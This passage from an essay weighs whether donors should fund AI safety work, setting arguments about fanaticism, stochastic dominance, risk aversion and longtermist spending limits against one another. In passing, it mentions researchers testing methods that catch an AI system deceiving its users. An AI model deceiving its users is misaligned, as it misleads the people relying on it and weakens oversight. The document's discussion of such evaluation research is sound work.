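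Refusing an exchange is harder to defend than it seems. In another of their examples, a project has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can replace it with one that has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. If the new project saves anyone, it will almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst it will save one fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the project has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks no number of lives can make up for the fall from 10% to 9.9% must reject at least one of these obvious improvements.

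Wilkinson adds further arguments against rejecting fanaticism:

1. **Small trades.** This is the same kind of sequence as the devil's, with lives saved in place of years. Wilkinson accepts that some people would rather refuse one of the trades than be fanatics, so the argument doesn't end here.
2. **Changes of scale.** Suppose no prize with a one-in-a-million chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some such prize is better than saving one life for certain, multiplying all the numbers by 1,000 changes which option is better, though the choice has the same structure. If no such prize is better than any certain gain, there must be two nearly identical probabilities such that no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial prize at the higher one.
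3. **Ancient Egypt.** If we judge outcomes by all the value in history, we should include our uncertainty about how good life was in ancient Egypt. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, the risky option has at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching every possible total, and a higher chance of reaching some. This is called stochastic dominance, and it is very hard to deny that it makes an option better. We may therefore have to prefer the risky option only because of uncertainty about events that neither option affects.
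4. **The Indus Valley.** Suppose the uncertainty is instead about the ancient Indus Valley, and years of research could remove it. Whatever we learned, we would then conclude that the risky option was no better than the safe one. But until we do the research, we have to prefer the risky option, even though we already know that we would change our minds.

Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism because rejecting it is worse. The arguments do show that rejecting it has unwelcome implications, but a donor who supports AI safety can accept those and stop somewhere along the devil's sequence, though they won't have a good explanation for stopping there. The probability falls to 1 in 26 million after about 17,000 exchanges, so someone who refuses the 25,000th can still act on the worker's odds.

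One such explanation is that value has an upper limit. If a billion good years are worth nearly as much as any longer life, the later tickets aren't worth the extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas object that if many wonderful things had already happened in distant galaxies, the world's value might be so close to the limit that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would add almost nothing.

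The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a complete theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory fails when values are huge, and that it can be rational to ignore it when it leads to paradox. On this view, Pascal can rationally refuse to hand over his wallet. But this leaves open how large the values have to be before we should stop using decision theory. A donor who only needs all future people together to count slightly more than everyone alive today is relying on a far smaller value than the devil's 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years.

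Christian Tarsney's alternative, as Wilkinson describes it, uses stochastic dominance as the general rule for choosing between risky options. When neither option dominates, the rule doesn't require us to choose the long shot. Because we don't know how many inhabited planets exist, we are very uncertain about the total value in the universe. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty makes many long shots dominate the safe option when their chance of success is at least one in a billion, and probably also when it is much lower.

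We can calculate how much uncertainty the rule requires. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a 1 in 26 million chance of a large enough prize. If the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, the risky option dominates when the middle half of the curve spans at least 52 million lives. Our uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe could easily be that large. The theory therefore supports AI safety without requiring us to pay every mugger, but it has the same kind of oddity as the Egypt argument, because it makes our choice depend on our uncertainty about life on distant planets.

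### Which risks does a donor want to avoid?

Risk aversion can make AI safety look better or worse, depending on which risk the donor dislikes, even though people often say they are too risk-averse to fund long shots.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a way to model risk aversion that gives good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. For example, squaring the probability makes a 50% chance of a gain count as only 25%. The table shows the effect on Lifland's programme at a risk of 0.38%. The last column gives the multiplier the programme needs to match global health.

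| What the donor dislikes | Probability that gets squared | Effect on the programme's value | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk aversion | None | None | 2.2 |
| Bad outcomes for the world | Humanity's 99.62% chance of survival | About twice as high | 1.1 |
| Making no difference | The programme's 1 in 26,000 chance of success | 26,000 times lower | 58,000 |

A donor who dislikes bad outcomes for the world gives extra weight to extinction, the worst outcome here, so AI safety nearly beats mosquito nets even when only people alive today count. A donor who dislikes making no difference prefers the nets, which are almost certain to save someone. Counting a future with 100 trillion people, 12,500 times the present population, wouldn't change that donor's mind. A large enough future would, because the donor squares the small probability of making a difference, which shrinks it but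 doesn't reduce it to zero.

The first attitude is easier to defend for someone who mainly wants to help others. The people a programme protects don't care which donor made the difference. If everyone were averse to the risk of making no difference, nobody would launch an interceptor, even though launching all of them would almost certainly save the world. Wanting some visible results is still understandable, and donors can get them by dividing their money between causes.

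### What if the numbers are made up?

Donors may also dislike relying on numbers that are little more than guesses, such as the share of the risk that Lifland's programme removes.

Pascal can base the probability of the mugger's story on evidence, and lower it as the promises become more extravagant. Donors can do the same with a charity that says a small grant will save the world. Giving the mugger's story a probability of exactly zero doesn't work because, as Kosonen explains, someone who starts at zero and updates on evidence in the usual way can never move above it, even after seeing the magic for themselves.

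Balfour shows what happens when people invent stories instead. The mugger warns Pascal's descendant that one route to the shops might cause a crash with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make a future leader more aggressive. He thinks such stories cancel out, but the mugger says they won't cancel exactly, and even the smallest difference should decide where he shops.

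AI safety has better evidence than this. Forecasters have debated the risk for years, and researchers can test whether a method catches an AI system that is deceiving its users. But some of the same uncertainty remains, because safety work can also do harm. If 30% of the work's possible effects on extinction are harmful, and harms are as large as benefits, the worker's net chance of preventing extinction falls from 1 in 26 million to 1 in 66 million. If 49% are harmful, it falls to about 1 in 1.3 billion. If donors can't tell whether a project is more likely to help than harm, a larger future increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so it gives them no extra reason to fund the project.

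The charge of fanaticism is the most serious complaint against funding AI safety at a risk of 0.38%. It also applies to the case based on people alive today, but it is stronger against people who rely on a very large future, because they can keep supporting a project even when its estimated effect is too small to check.

### Does the longtermist argument demand too much?

Shulman and Thornley grant that the risks are substantial, but they object that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". It supports spending more to prevent catastrophes, but it also supports imposing extreme burdens on people alive today for very small reductions in risk.

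Suppose a government could remove a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. That would save, in expectation, eight of the 8 billion people alive today, which is worth $80 million at $10 million per life. If the government also counts 100 trillion future people at the same value, it should pay up to $1 trillion. If it counts 10²⁴ future people, it should pay more than any economy could afford.

For this reason, Shulman and Thornley tell longtermists not to mix the two methods by counting future lives in a programme's cost per life and then telling a government that the programme is cheap by the standards it uses for present lives. A government that accepted every proposal of this kind would soon spend more than most of its citizens would tolerate.

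Toby Ord disagreed that longtermism has this consequence. He pointed out that many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad without adding up all the people who might have lived. Someone might feel, for example, that each generation has a duty to the thousands of generations before it not to be the last. Such views can support more spending than an ordinary cost-benefit test would, without supporting unlimited spending.

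Ord also argued that counting everyone equally doesn't settle how much a government may demand of its citizens. Most people think a person's moral importance doesn't depend on where they were born, but few conclude that governments should force citizens to give up nearly everything for people abroad. Longtermists can accept similar limits on what we must sacrifice for people in the future. They can also take into account what voters will accept and doubts about their own moral views.

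Ord's own proposals are modest. He wrote that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risks. He suggested spending at least 100 times as much, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps 1% of world output in the long run. He thought this was similar to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, which he put at 2% of annual US GDP.

They replied that the $400 billion would cover ten years, so on Ord's figure it comes to about 0.2% of GDP a year. They agreed that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot, and said they were objecting to the argument from the enormous number of future people. But they thought the other arguments give governments too little guidance, because governments can't use them to work out how much a programme has to reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs.

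Ord shows that a longtermist can consistently refuse to impose extreme sacrifices by accepting limits on what governments may demand, but he doesn't say exactly where those limits are. Cost-benefit analysis gives governments a definite test, but when the risk is low, it fails to justify much of the spending that longtermists want.

A donor or a government could also limit how much the future counts. Suppose all future people together count for at most 100 times as much as everyone alive today. Removing the one-in-a-billion risk is then worth about $8 billion instead of $1 trillion. Lifland's programme would still pass the donor's test at a risk of 0.38%, even if returns have fallen 18-fold, because passing requires a multiplier of only about 40, which is below the limit. The limit is as arbitrary as a cut-off for small probabilities, and once the value of the future reaches it, additional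 people add nothing. Anyone who adopts it must accept some of the odd consequences that Beckstead and Thomas describe.
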